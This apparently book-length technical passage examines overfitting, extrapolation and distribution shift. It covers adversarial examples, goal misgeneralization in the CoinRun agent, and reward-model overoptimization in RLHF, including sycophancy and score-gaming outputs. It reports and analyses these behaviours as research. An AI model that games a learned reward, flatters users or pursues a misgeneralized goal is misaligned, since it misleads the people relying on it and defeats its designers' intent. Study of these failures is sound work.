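In the linear example, the new inputs stayed in a familiar range despite covariate shift. Much farther out, the exact polynomial fits to Runge's function produced enormous values. ReLU networks extrapolate less extremely. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks on various curved functions and tracked their predictions outward from the origin. Almost immediately outside the range of the training data, the predictions became nearly linear, with straight lines accounting for more than 99 percent of their variation. For very wide two-layer networks whose parameters barely change in training, Xu and colleagues proved that the slope approaches a constant and that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/distance.

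Extrapolating along a straight line gives wrong values for most functions, but the error grows slowly. If a network continued Runge's function beyond x = 1 along its tangent at that point, it would predict about −0.04 at x = 2, where the true value is 0.01.

The networks' straight-line extrapolations were correct when the target function was itself linear and the training inputs covered every direction from the origin. If some directions were missing, the networks could extrapolate even linear functions badly. Xu and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations do harm in a similar way. If camels appear only in deserts, the training data are missing other combinations, such as camels on grass.

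When a classifier's scores follow straight lines, it can become extremely confident far from the training data. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities based on the differences between them. With two classes, a difference of 1 gives the leading class a probability of 73 percent, and a difference of 10 gives it 99.995 percent. If the lines have different slopes, these differences grow with distance. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU classifier's confidence in some class therefore approaches 100 percent along almost every ray from the origin, provided only that no two classes have scores with identical slopes.

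The result follows from the architecture, so it holds whether or not the network fits its training data exactly. By contrast, a network built from Gaussian bumps around the training points gives every class nearly the same probability far from those points, because all the bumps fade to zero. Hein and colleagues reduced the confidence of ReLU networks on noise images by adding such images to the training set and penalizing confident predictions on them and on images close to them.

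Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found what looks like the opposite. They tested image and text models on eight datasets with unfamiliar inputs, including sketches, blurred faces and skin images from another country. The easier it was for a separate classifier to distinguish the new inputs from the training data, the closer the models' outputs came to a constant, which was roughly the best prediction a model could make without seeing the input. For a classification model, this prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels, and is usually very uncertain.

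Kang and colleagues traced this to the way each layer of a trained network responds strongly to only a few directions in its input space. Familiar inputs produce features that line up with these directions, but the features of unfamiliar inputs often don't, so they shrink from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the network's biases, which together come close to the best constant prediction. In a simplified theory, Kang and colleagues show that the few strong directions result from gradient descent's tendency to find small weights among networks that fit the training data. This kind of inductive bias can therefore keep the predictions of a network that fits its training data exactly closer to a constant on unfamiliar inputs.

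The two sets of findings concern different ways of differing from the training data. Hein and colleagues multiply an input by an ever larger number, while Kang and colleagues mostly change what an image contains and keep its pixels in the normal range. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by 100 multiplies the output by 100. Suppose an unfamiliar photograph produces scores a tenth as large as a familiar one's, so the network's confidence is low. Multiplying the unfamiliar photograph's pixel values by 100 would make its scores ten times as large as the familiar one's. Real pixel values have an upper limit, so, as Hein and colleagues point out, their theorem doesn't directly apply to images. It is more relevant to inputs with no natural upper limit, such as sums of money or uncalibrated sensor readings.

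The drift toward a constant has known exceptions. It did not occur for inputs that an attacker had deliberately altered, or for a model that estimates age from photographs of faces. When Kang and colleagues added speckled noise to the faces, the model predicted higher and higher ages, perhaps because the rough texture resembled wrinkles. One of the eight tests is also weaker than the others because its shifted set of product reviews included only those that the model had misclassified, and models tend to be less confident about such cases anyway.

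Cautious outputs can still lead to bad decisions. Kang and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 task in which a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong label lost 4, and declining to answer earned 0. They trained one model to predict the points for each option. As images became less like the training data, its predictions moved toward the averages, −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for declining, so it declined more often. An ordinary classifier also became less certain, but it always named its most likely class and lost points.

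### Accuracy on familiar and shifted test sets

Most shifts that engineers measure are milder than these. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on pairs of test sets, one familiar and one shifted. The pairs included variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, and wildlife photographs. Models that were more accurate on the familiar set were nearly always more accurate on the shifted one, and either accuracy could be predicted from the other. This relation held across architectures, training set sizes and lengths of training. It is evidence against the idea that longer training routinely improves accuracy on familiar data while reducing it on shifted data. According to *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), several earlier benchmark studies had also found this correlation.

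Despite the strong correlation, models in these comparisons were almost always less accurate on the shifted set, so even the best model on both sets could make many more errors after the shift. Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations in some cases, including certain artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and a tissue classification task.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found conditions under which exact fitting reverses the positive correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. They trained over 400 networks in different configurations on satellite images in which the region was a spurious clue to the label, and added label noise with a probability of one half. Among networks that fit the noisy labels exactly, those more accurate on familiar data tended to be less accurate on shifted data. Without the added noise,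 the correlation was positive even though the networks still fit every label. It was also positive, though weaker, when the labels were noisy but early stopping, regularization or a narrower network prevented an exact fit.

This is more direct evidence against exact fitting than the experiments on small groups, because it compares exact and inexact fits to the same noisy data. But a negative correlation among exact fits doesn't show that they were less accurate on the shifted images than the networks that stopped early. The reversal also occurred only with both noisy labels and a spurious clue. In a similar experiment with colored handwritten digits, the reversal appeared only at the higher noise rates.

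Sanyal and colleagues explain the reversal with a linear classifier that puts small weights on many features irrelevant to the label. Suppose 1,000 such features each have a weight of 0.01, and a shift moves each one by 0.2 in the unfavorable direction. The score changes by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 2, enough to reverse a prediction whose score was 1. Their theorem requires the shift to be unfavorable on average, and a shift in the opposite direction would not reverse that prediction.

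In their linear simulations with noisy labels, more training data raised accuracy on data like the training data but lowered it on shifted data. If the noise rate stays the same, a larger training set contains more wrong labels, and fitting them all spreads weight over more irrelevant features. Similarly, the stored-noise term β × n/R_k in the formula for the minimum-norm fit grows with n when the number of weak directions is fixed.

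Sanyal and colleagues also mention exceptions that don't depend on label noise. Earlier studies found that the correlation holds for most but not all datasets and configurations, that the relationship can be curved when the shift changes the mix of subgroups, and that fine-tuning two-layer linear networks can involve a tradeoff between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

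A system that acts can fail after a shift without becoming less competent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

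Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, and distinguish it from a loss of capability, in which an agent gets stuck or dies. Both lead to low reward, so you can't tell them apart by a measure like test error. The researchers consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to cause very bad outcomes, while an incompetent agent mainly causes accidents.

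The designers had rewarded exactly what they wanted, unlike the designers of the boat-racing agent that circled for bonus items. But in training, running to the end and running to the coin always earned the same reward, so the reward favored neither, much as the eleven points left the curve between them undetermined. The agent's inductive bias determined which behavior it learned. Langosco and colleagues suggest that running right was easier to learn.

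Changing the training data helped, as it did with the unbalanced photographs. Placing the coin at random in only 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, describes a replication in which the coin appeared anywhere in the last fifth of each training level. This was enough variety for the agent to find coins anywhere in the level.

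## Inputs found by search: adversarial examples and learned reward models

A model that fits its training data exactly can also fail when only the way of choosing inputs changes. Searching for inputs the model gets wrong, or for the input with the highest predicted score, can turn up errors too rare to affect test error much.

### How a search finds rare errors

Suppose every input has a true reward between 0 and 1, and someone trains a model to predict it from 1,000 labels with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The model fits every label exactly with a narrow spike around each training input, like the predictor Haas and colleagues constructed. Each spike covers one millionth of the inputs. The model is wrong only inside the spikes, where its error equals the noise in the corresponding label.

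Together the spikes cover a thousandth of the inputs. The squared error inside them averages 1, so fitting the noise adds only 0.001 to the mean squared error. But the largest of 1,000 such noise terms is typically about 3.2, so the tallest spike overstates the true reward by about 3.2, even though no true reward exceeds 1.

A guarantee about average error doesn't rule this out. If the mean squared error is 0.001, errors of 3.2 or more can affect at most about one input in 10,000, since any more would push the average too high. Ten random inputs would probably include none of these errors, but a search through a million could find about a hundred.

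The chance that at least one random input lands in a spike is about 1 percent for 10 inputs and about 63 percent for 1,000. Half of the spikes point down, and some of those that point up are too low to beat a good ordinary input, so not every spike misleads the search. The table shows the result of drawing inputs at random and keeping the one with the highest predicted reward, assuming that true rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

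| Inputs searched | Chance that the winner is in a spike | Winner's average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 3% | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 27% | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 96% | 0.64 |
| all | 100% | 0.73 |

A search of 100 inputs does very well, and a search of 10,000 does much worse, though the model and its test error are the same. The input selected by the exhaustive search has a predicted reward of about 3.9.

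### Wrong labels within an attacker's reach

An attacker who makes adversarial examples searches only near a given input. Whether this search can find an error depends on how close the nearest spike is to that input.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that with enough data, a classifier that fits wrong labels can make errors close to almost every input. Suppose the inputs fall into 100 equally common clusters, each containing a single class, and 1 percent of the labels are wrong. With about 76,000 training examples, there is a 95 percent chance that every cluster contains at least one mislabeled example. Any classifier that fits all the labels is then wrong somewhere in every cluster, so an attacker who can move an input anywhere within its cluster can always cause a mistake. Test error could still be zero, because the classifier might be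 wrong only at the mislabeled points.

They tested this on a toy problem made from one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1. They made 4,000 training examples by copying the two images and adding random noise to the pixels of each copy, then flipped a share of the labels. They trained a network until it fit every label, if it could, and attacked it by changing each pixel by up to a quarter of its range. When the copies were almost identical, the network couldn't memorize the flipped labels, and both its test error and its error under attack stayed low. With more pixel noise it could memorize them, and for some shares of flipped labels, error under attack then rose sharply while test error stayed close to zero.

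In the network's internal representation, most of the altered images from successful attacks were also close to mislabeled training examples of the opposite class, as the theorem predicts. Early in training, when the network had learned the correct labels but not yet the wrong ones, far fewer attacks succeeded. This is good evidence that fitting the wrong labels caused much of the vulnerability in the toy problem. On the full MNIST set, error under attack again rose much faster than test error as the share of random labels increased.

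A common defense is adversarial training, in which the network trains on inputs that an attacker has already altered. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15 percent of MNIST. An ordinary network fit every label, while an adversarially trained one got 997 training examples wrong, 994 of which had random labels. So the defense works partly by not fitting noise, although the network still fit most of the more than 7,000 randomly labeled images. An adversarially trained network also tends not to fit correctly labeled but unusual images, because the training can't easily distinguish them from mislabeled ones. In one set of image classifiers, the strongest version of adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered test images from 95 to 82 percent.

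Wrong labels are one cause of adversarial examples, but Sanyal and colleagues found that removing them does not make a network robust. They also blame training's tendency to produce simple boundaries, which can pass too close to the data.

The theorem assumes tight clusters that each contain a single class, which real photographs may not form. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, dropped that assumption. They proved that for any distribution over a bounded region, with enough training data, every model that fits noisy labels exactly is vulnerable to attack on at least a quarter of inputs. The amount of data needed depends on how many small balls it takes to cover the region. For MNIST, with changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, they roughly estimate 10^784 examples, although experiments show the effect with 50,000.

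No general theorem can close that gap, because some exact fits are robust. Paleka and Sanyal showed that for inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, some classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy labels in d dimensions and still resist nearly all small attacks. The training inputs are so far apart that an attacker starting from a typical input can't reach any of them. The vulnerability of real networks must therefore depend on which exact fit training finds, or on how real data are distributed. In Paleka and Sanyal's experiments, mistakes by human labelers also harmed robustness less than the same number of random mistakes.

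### Many small changes at once

Minimum-norm linear regression spreads the noise over a huge number of small coefficients rather than producing isolated spikes. An attacker can exploit all these coefficients at once by changing many features slightly.

In the earlier linear example, with 1,000 training examples and 100,000 weak directions, fitting the noise added only 0.02σ² to the test error. Each noise term e adds e/10 times a vector of squared length 10 to the coefficients, which increases their squared length by about e²/10. The 1,000 additions are nearly perpendicular, so their sum has a squared length of about 100σ², or a length of about 10σ. Moving an input by 0.1 in the direction of this sum changes the prediction by about 0.1 × 10σ = σ, as much as the noise in a typical label. The inputs have a length of about 4.5, so this is a change of about 2 percent. A change of the same size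 in a random direction would typically move the prediction by only 0.003σ.

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that adversarial risk can grow without limit as data accumulate. Adversarial risk is the average squared error after an attacker moves each input by up to a fixed distance in the worst direction. The squared length that the noise adds to the coefficients is of order nσ² divided by the total weak variance. Benign overfitting requires the total weak variance to become small compared with n, so this length grows without limit unless the noise also shrinks quickly enough. Test error then approaches the Bayes error while adversarial risk goes to infinity, even if the true function is robust.

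This result depends on the noise. Without label noise, the minimum-norm fit is a projection of the true coefficients, so its norm can't exceed theirs. Hao and Zhang conclude that fitting noise, not overparameterization, makes the model fragile.

A ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients, but it also removes some of the signal. In the linear example, suppose the signal's variance is 5σ² and the penalty acts like 90 extra units of weak variance. The same attack on the stored noise now moves the prediction by 0.1σ instead of σ, but the excess test error rises from about 0.02σ² to 0.05σ². Hao and Zhang proved that under further conditions, including a signal spread over many directions, no penalty avoids this trade-off. As data accumulate, either adversarial risk grows without limit or test error falls much more slowly than with the exact fit. If the signal is confined to a few known directions,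 a model that uses only those directions can be both accurate and robust.

They extended the first result to very wide two-layer networks whose parameters barely move in training, but ran no experiments. By contrast, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still come close to the lowest possible error, with or without an attack, if the attacker's changes are moderate. Hao and Zhang attribute the difference to the low noise in that setting. In Ranade and Sahai's example, attackers could easily fool a linear predictor trained on noiseless labels, so fitting noise is not the only way a linear model can become fragile.

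The blog post *Normal Gradients of Kernel Interpolants* (2026) gives a geometric version of the argument. It assumes that the data lie on a curved d-dimensional surface inside a space with many more dimensions, as photographs might among all possible images. A kernel fit can be fairly smooth along the surface but very steep in the directions that lead off it. New examples from the same source also lie on the surface, so testing on them does not detect the steepness, but an attacker can move an input off the surface. For the Laplace kernel with d greater than 2, the post estimates that the distance an attacker needs to move an input shrinks in proportion to n^(−(d−2)/(2d)), where n is the number of training examples. On a ten-dimensional surface, a thousand times as much data would make that distance about 16 times shorter.

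The derivation is heuristic, though the post's simulations agree with it. The theorems on fixed dimensions show that a Laplace kernel that fits noise exactly keeps some excess error even along the surface, so the post overstates the fit's accuracy when it describes the predictions there as optimal.

### Fitting a score and maximizing a fitted score

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fit a reward model, a network that predicts which outputs people will prefer, by adjusting its parameters to match human judgments on a given set of outputs. They then keep those parameters fixed and train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A reward model can be accurate on typical outputs and still give its highest score to a terrible one.

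Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, draws a similar distinction between overfitting and overoptimization. An overfitted model does well on its training data but badly on held-out data from the same task. In overoptimization, the model gets higher scores from the reward model, but the scores stop tracking what users want. Lambert's examples include confident, long-winded answers that are no more helpful, and repeated rare words that happen to raise the score. He says neither of these examples involves memorizing training data.

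The two problems can still be connected. In the spike example, the search overoptimizes a score whose errors all come from fitted noise. Lambert lists overfitting during reward-model training as one possible source of error.

In a 2022 experiment that Lambert describes, Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and then trained a language model against one of the two. Both scores rose at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, gains on the reward model used in training no longer carried over to the other. The two reward models had the same task but different data, so this gap reflects errors specific to one half of the data. Comparing the scores can't reveal errors that both models share. If human raters favor flattery, for instance, both models will learn to reward it. Lambert connects this kind of preference data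 to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which became extreme in an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the decline systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every output would have been too expensive, so they let one large reward model, the "gold standard", stand in for human judgment. They used its judgments to train smaller proxy reward models, then optimized a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score. In one method, called best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favorite. The other was reinforcement learning. They measured how far the result had moved from the original language model by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.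 The gold score followed simple curves:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

α measures how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β measures how strongly overoptimization then lowers it. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers, and returns to its starting level at d = 5.

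*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the finding as a rise and fall that is less pronounced for larger reward models and larger training sets. So larger models and more data helped, at least when a separate reward model scored the answers. We can't tell from those scores how people would have rated the same answers.

Karwowski and colleagues also showed that the same rise and fall can happen without any fitting. For small artificial decision problems, such as moving around a grid, they wrote down a true reward and an imperfect proxy for it, then computed what an agent would do as it pursued the proxy harder. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3 percent of 30,400 runs. There were no labels to fit, so overfitting can't explain the drop.

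They trace it to the limits on what an agent can do. Suppose an agent divides its resources between two activities in amounts a and b, with 2a + b at most 1. The true reward is a + 0.2b and the proxy is a + b. Starting from zero, the agent improves the proxy fastest by increasing both amounts equally. This also improves the true reward, which reaches 0.4 when a and b are both one third and the resources run out. After that, the agent can raise the proxy only by trading a for b, and it ends with a = 0 and b = 1. The proxy has then risen from 0.67 to 1, but the true reward has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2.

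### When overoptimization becomes catastrophic

How badly a hard search goes depends heavily on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a measure equal to the true goal plus an independent error. If both are normally distributed, choosing options with ever higher measures keeps improving the goal, but more and more slowly. If the goal has an upper limit and the error's tail falls exponentially, the goal improves and then levels off. If the error instead follows a power law, which makes enormous errors more common, the goal improves at first and then falls back to the average of options chosen at random.

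In the spike example, with normal noise, a noise term of 3.8 is about 27 times rarer than one of 2.8. A predicted reward of 3.8 is therefore much more likely to combine noise of 2.8 with a true reward of 1 than noise of 3.8 with a true reward of 0. So the input that exhaustive search selected still had an average true reward of 0.73, compared with 0.5 for a random input. With a million labels and correspondingly smaller spikes, that average would be about 0.80.

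If the normal noise is replaced with heavier-tailed noise of the same variance, such as a rescaled t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the mean squared error is still 0.001, but the tallest spike is typically almost 7 above the truth. Noise of that size is less than twice as rare as noise one unit smaller, so a very high prediction contains little information about the true reward. The winner's average true reward is about 0.55 with 1,000 labels and 0.51 with a million. Some writers on AI alignment call this limit catastrophic because the search selects only for errors. But the outcome is no worse than picking at random, so whether it is a disaster depends on how bad a random choice would be.

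For one version of this case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for how selective a search can safely be. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, narrowing the choice beyond the top 14 percent of options can be counterproductive. Choosing safely from the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

These results assume that errors are independent of the goal, which is often unrealistic. An argument written to manipulate its judges may earn a high rating because it is bad in a way they can't detect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which errors have heavier tails for worse options, and a harder search makes the true outcome worse without limit. Light tails don't guarantee safety either. Suppose true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If every option has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 2, a harder search keeps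 finding better options. Removing the errors from all options with true values above 1 or below −1 makes a hard search do worse, because it then almost always picks an overestimated option whose true value is at most 1.

In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, someone chooses a content recommender using a measure that underestimates how easily its user becomes addicted. Across 100,000 candidate recommenders, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The candidate that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, had a true satisfaction score of only 986, while the best candidate's was 56,539. The simulation is very simple, but it shows that choosing the option with the highest score can lead to a very bad choice even when the measure correlates highly with true satisfaction across all options.

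### Overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang write that overfitting "can be regarded as an instance of Goodhart's law". Training loss is the measure and test loss is the goal, and past some point lowering training loss may raise test loss. Some machine learning researchers make the stronger claim that optimizing any proxy efficiently enough worsens the goal it stands for, and they cite overfitting as the best-understood case.

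The broad comparison is fair, and the degree-10 polynomial is a good example of it. The stronger claim is not true as a general law. Wide networks reach the lowest possible training loss, and in many double descent experiments they had lower test error than smaller networks that fit the training set less closely. Supporters of the stronger claim know this and list greater capacity among the remedies for overfitting. But if a model with more capacity can optimize the proxy completely without harming the goal, efficient optimization alone is not enough to cause the harm.

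The mathematics of heavy tails doesn't transfer easily either, because it assumes that the error in the measure is independent of the goal. That assumption fails completely at the point where interpolation begins. All exact fits have zero training loss, so the gap between their training and test loss is determined entirely by the test loss. The outcome there depends on inductive bias. El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that their analysis does not yet predict when overfitting will do harm, and they leave open whether it can explain double descent or the success of exact fits.

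Once training loss reaches its minimum, further optimization can't lower it, but a learned reward score usually has no natural limit, so the search can continue into stranger and stranger outputs. When the measure itself is wrong, like the score in the boat-racing game, collecting more data with the same measure doesn't correct it.

### Which remedies carry over

Early stopping works for both problems. In the spike example, a search that stops after 100 inputs finds an average true reward of 0.98, while one that continues to 10,000 finds 0.64. Engineers fitting a model can decide when to stop by checking held-out labels. Engineers maximizing a reward model also need someone to judge new outputs, because the search moves toward outputs that the original labeled set doesn't contain. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that provably avoids the drop in true reward in the decision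 problems they studied.

A related remedy is to limit how far the search can move from ordinary outputs. Developers usually do this by limiting the KL divergence from the original language model, but a search can still exploit a rare, enormous error. Suppose the original model produces a certain output once in a million times, and the reward model scores it 1,000 points too high. Raising its probability to 1 percent increases the average score by 10 points, while the KL divergence is only about 0.08. By comparison, picking the best of ten answers gives a divergence of about 1.4.

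The chi-squared divergence, which depends on the squared ratio of new to old probabilities, is about 100 in the same case, so limiting it would prevent the shift. It also bounds the rise in the average overestimate, which can be no more than the square root of the product of the divergence and the variance of the errors under the original model. In the spike example, this bound is about 0.07 for a search that keeps the best of 10 inputs, which is useful, but about 0.7 for the best of 1,000, which is almost worthless on a scale from 0 to 1. Limiting the divergence also prevents the language model from greatly increasing the probability of a rare output that really is excellent.

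Averaging several models reduces errors that they don't share. If five people each collect their own 1,000 labels and train a spiky predictor, a spike in one model counts for only a fifth of its height in the average, and the tallest spike falls from about 3.2 to about 0.7. With heavy-tailed errors, one enormous error can still dominate the average, so El-Mhamdi and Hoang recommend more robust ways of combining measures. The median of the five models, for example, has a spike only where at least three of the models do. Neither the average nor the median corrects errors that the models share, such as when all five sets of labels come from raters who like flattery.

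Making the model larger, which often cures overfitting, is less dependable here. Gao and colleagues' larger reward models did decline less, but more parameters can't correct a preference that the raters really have, and a more capable language model may be better at finding the remaining errors.

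## Language models: repeated text, fine-tuning and training past a perfect score

Most of a language model's training ends far from an exact fit. Developers begin with pretraining, which trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. They then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of examples and often train it further with reinforcement learning. A model usually comes close to an exact fit only when it is trained on a small amount of data many times.

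### Which stages reach an exact fit

The loss in pretraining is cross-entropy. It would be zero only if the model were certain of every next token, but most sentences can continue in more than one way. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, fitted a curve to the test losses of six small models, where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

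loss = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)

On this curve, no amount of computation brings the loss below 2.365, which corresponds to giving the actual next token a probability of about 9 percent. This floor plays the same role as the Bayes error. Its value depends on the text and on how the text is divided into tokens, and six small models aren't enough to estimate it precisely.

The floor on loss applies to new text. A model could get below it on its training text by memorizing, since the same long passage rarely appears there with two different endings. But if training uses each passage only once, the model predicts the passage before learning from it, so its training loss is in effect a test loss.

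Developers increasingly train language models on the same text more than once. Chudnovsky and colleagues say developers must do this because they have used up the high-quality public text. They cite an earlier finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that repeating a whole collection up to about four times works almost as well as training on new text. Some documents recur more often than that, because software for removing duplicates misses many near-copies. A model can therefore memorize parts of its training text while its loss on the rest stays well above zero.

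Reinforcement learning on thousands of problems also does not reach an exact fit. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 20 passes over a set of math problems. Its success rate on those problems rose from 69 percent after five passes to 77 percent at the end. Over the same period, its accuracy on other problems stayed at about 72 percent, so by that measure the closer fit neither helped nor hurt.

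### Text repeated many times

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, made a small part of the training text easy to memorize by repeating it. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In their main experiments, 90 percent of the tokens came from text the model saw once and 10 percent from a small repeated pool. The pool could be 1 percent of the total, repeated 10 times, or 0.01 percent, repeated 1,000 times.

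Repeating data either a few times or very many times did little damage. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when 0.1 percent of the data was repeated about 100 times. It then predicted new text about as well as an ordinary model half its size.

The damage from repeated text peaked at about the point where the loss on that text approached zero. When repeated text made up 90 percent of training, test loss fell, rose and fell again during a single run, as it had for image classifiers trained on wrong labels. Test loss followed the same pattern as models grew. With 1,220 repeats, models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times their size, while a model with a billion parameters performed like one 0.8 times its size, so the second fall undid only part of the damage.

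The repeated text was genuine, so wrong labels can't explain the peak. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that memorizing the pool uses up much of the model's capacity, and they give a rough example. A model with 800 million parameters typically has a loss of 2.0, and one half its size has a loss of 2.2. If the larger model memorizes the repeated tenth of its data and does only as well as the smaller one on the rest, its training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98. Memorizing therefore lowers the training loss slightly, even though it makes the model worse at predicting new text. The harm should be smaller for a tiny pool, which takes little capacity to memorize, and for a large pool that the model sees too few times to memorize.

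Repeated training data harmed copying more than average test loss suggested. When 3 percent of the training tokens were repeats, the worst number of repeats raised general test loss as much as making the model 1.15 times smaller. On a test of copying, in which the same paragraph of *Harry Potter* appeared eleven times in a row, the damage was equivalent to making the model three times smaller. At the last three appearances of "Potters", a very small model trained without repeats gave "ters" a probability above 97 percent after "Pot", while one trained with repeats gave it less than 4 percent. Repetition also disproportionately damaged induction heads, the internal circuits that find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it.

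Hernandez and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, so the small models trained for much longer relative to their size. Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated the experiment with text proportional to model size and found the peak again. At the worst number of repeats, test loss was 1.0 to 4.2 percent higher than without repetition. Loss falls very slowly as computation increases, so even these small differences correspond to a lot of computation. Their largest model, with 344 million parameters, did no better than a model trained without repeats on about two thirds of the computation. They are confident in the peak itself but regard the exact fraction as uncertain.

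They also reproduced the peak in linear regression. The labels contain no random error, but the model sees only some of the features that determine them. The missing features act like noise, and every copy of an example contains the same noise. Suppose the model has 1,000 coefficients and 10,000 training examples, of which 9,000 appear once. The other 1,000 places can hold new examples or copies, and a standard large-sample calculation gives these errors:

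| What fills the other 1,000 places | Added test error, as a share of the noise variance |
|---|---|
| 1,000 different examples | 11.1% |
| 100 examples, 10 copies each | 14.8% |
| 10 examples, 100 copies each | 13.3% |
| nothing | 12.5% |

With ten copies, the fit removes about half of the error on each repeated example. With 100 copies, it removes more than 90% of the error, but only ten such examples can distort the coefficients. In both cases, the model would have done better without the repeated examples.

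### Fine-tuning to near-zero loss

Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, fine-tuned language models on 2,000 short passages of fiction until the training loss was close to zero, which took about 20 passes through the data. They call this hyperfitting. Each model then continued new texts by always choosing the token with the highest predicted probability, a method that tends to make language models repeat themselves. Human raters compared the results with the original continuations, and the table gives the percentage of the models' longer continuations that they judged at least as good as the original.

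| Model | Before | After hyperfitting |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 4.9 | 34.3 |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 17.1 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 25.6 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 34.4 | 52.4 |

The improvement is partly due to the weak starting point. The ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored 38.5 percent when it chose its tokens partly at random, a standard way to avoid repetition. That is not far below the hyperfitted model's 42.9 percent.

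Hyperfitting raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average test loss on the original texts from about 2.6 to 4.6, because it made the model extremely confident. One text contained the words "Manchester City". After "Manchester", the ordinary model gave "United" a probability of 42 percent and "City" 21 percent. The hyperfitted model gave them 93 and 2 percent. Its loss on "City" was therefore 3.9 instead of 1.6, although both models ranked the two words in the same order. A method that always picks the top token uses only the ranking, so the excess confidence doesn't affect it.

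The models rarely copied their training passages. Fewer than 2 percent of the generated texts shared a run of more than ten tokens with the fine-tuning data, and blocking such copying barely changed the ratings. The raters did not judge whether the continuations were true.

Greater confidence doesn't explain the improvement either. In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) sharpened the original model's probabilities until it was as confident as the hyperfitted one; sharpening doesn't change how the model ranks tokens. Distinct tokens made up 40 percent of the original model's text, with or without sharpening, and 68 percent of the hyperfitted model's. The two models' top-ranked tokens differed 43 percent of the time. These measurements confirm that hyperfitting reduces repetition, but the researchers did not ask readers in this comparison which text they preferred.

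The training passages only partly determined the resulting model's predictions. When Carlsson and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same 2,000 passages in a different order, its most probable token differed roughly 30 percent of the time. Hyperfitting on news articles produced an average rating of 66 percent, compared with 41 percent for fiction. The researchers consider hyperfitting distinct from double descent, partly because the benefit appears after only a few passes through the data, as the training loss approaches zero, rather than after long training at a low loss.

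### Wrong labels in attention layers

Theorems on benign overfitting in transformers cover a much simpler task than writing text. *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (2024) analyzes a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that decides how much weight each token of an input receives. The layer learns to classify inputs, some of which are mislabeled. Each input contains some tokens that indicate the true class and others that are irrelevant. To fit a wrong label, the layer can put its weight on an irrelevant token that happens to match that label. This needn't harm predictions on new inputs, because their irrelevant tokens are different.

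Whether fitting wrong labels does harm depends on the strength of the signal relative to the noise and on the number of training examples. At a fixed signal strength, a layer with many examples doesn't fit the wrong labels at all, while one with fewer can fit them harmlessly. If the noise dominates, fitting it interferes with learning the signal. The accompanying experiments trained only the final attention weights of a larger network, with 10 percent of the labels wrong.

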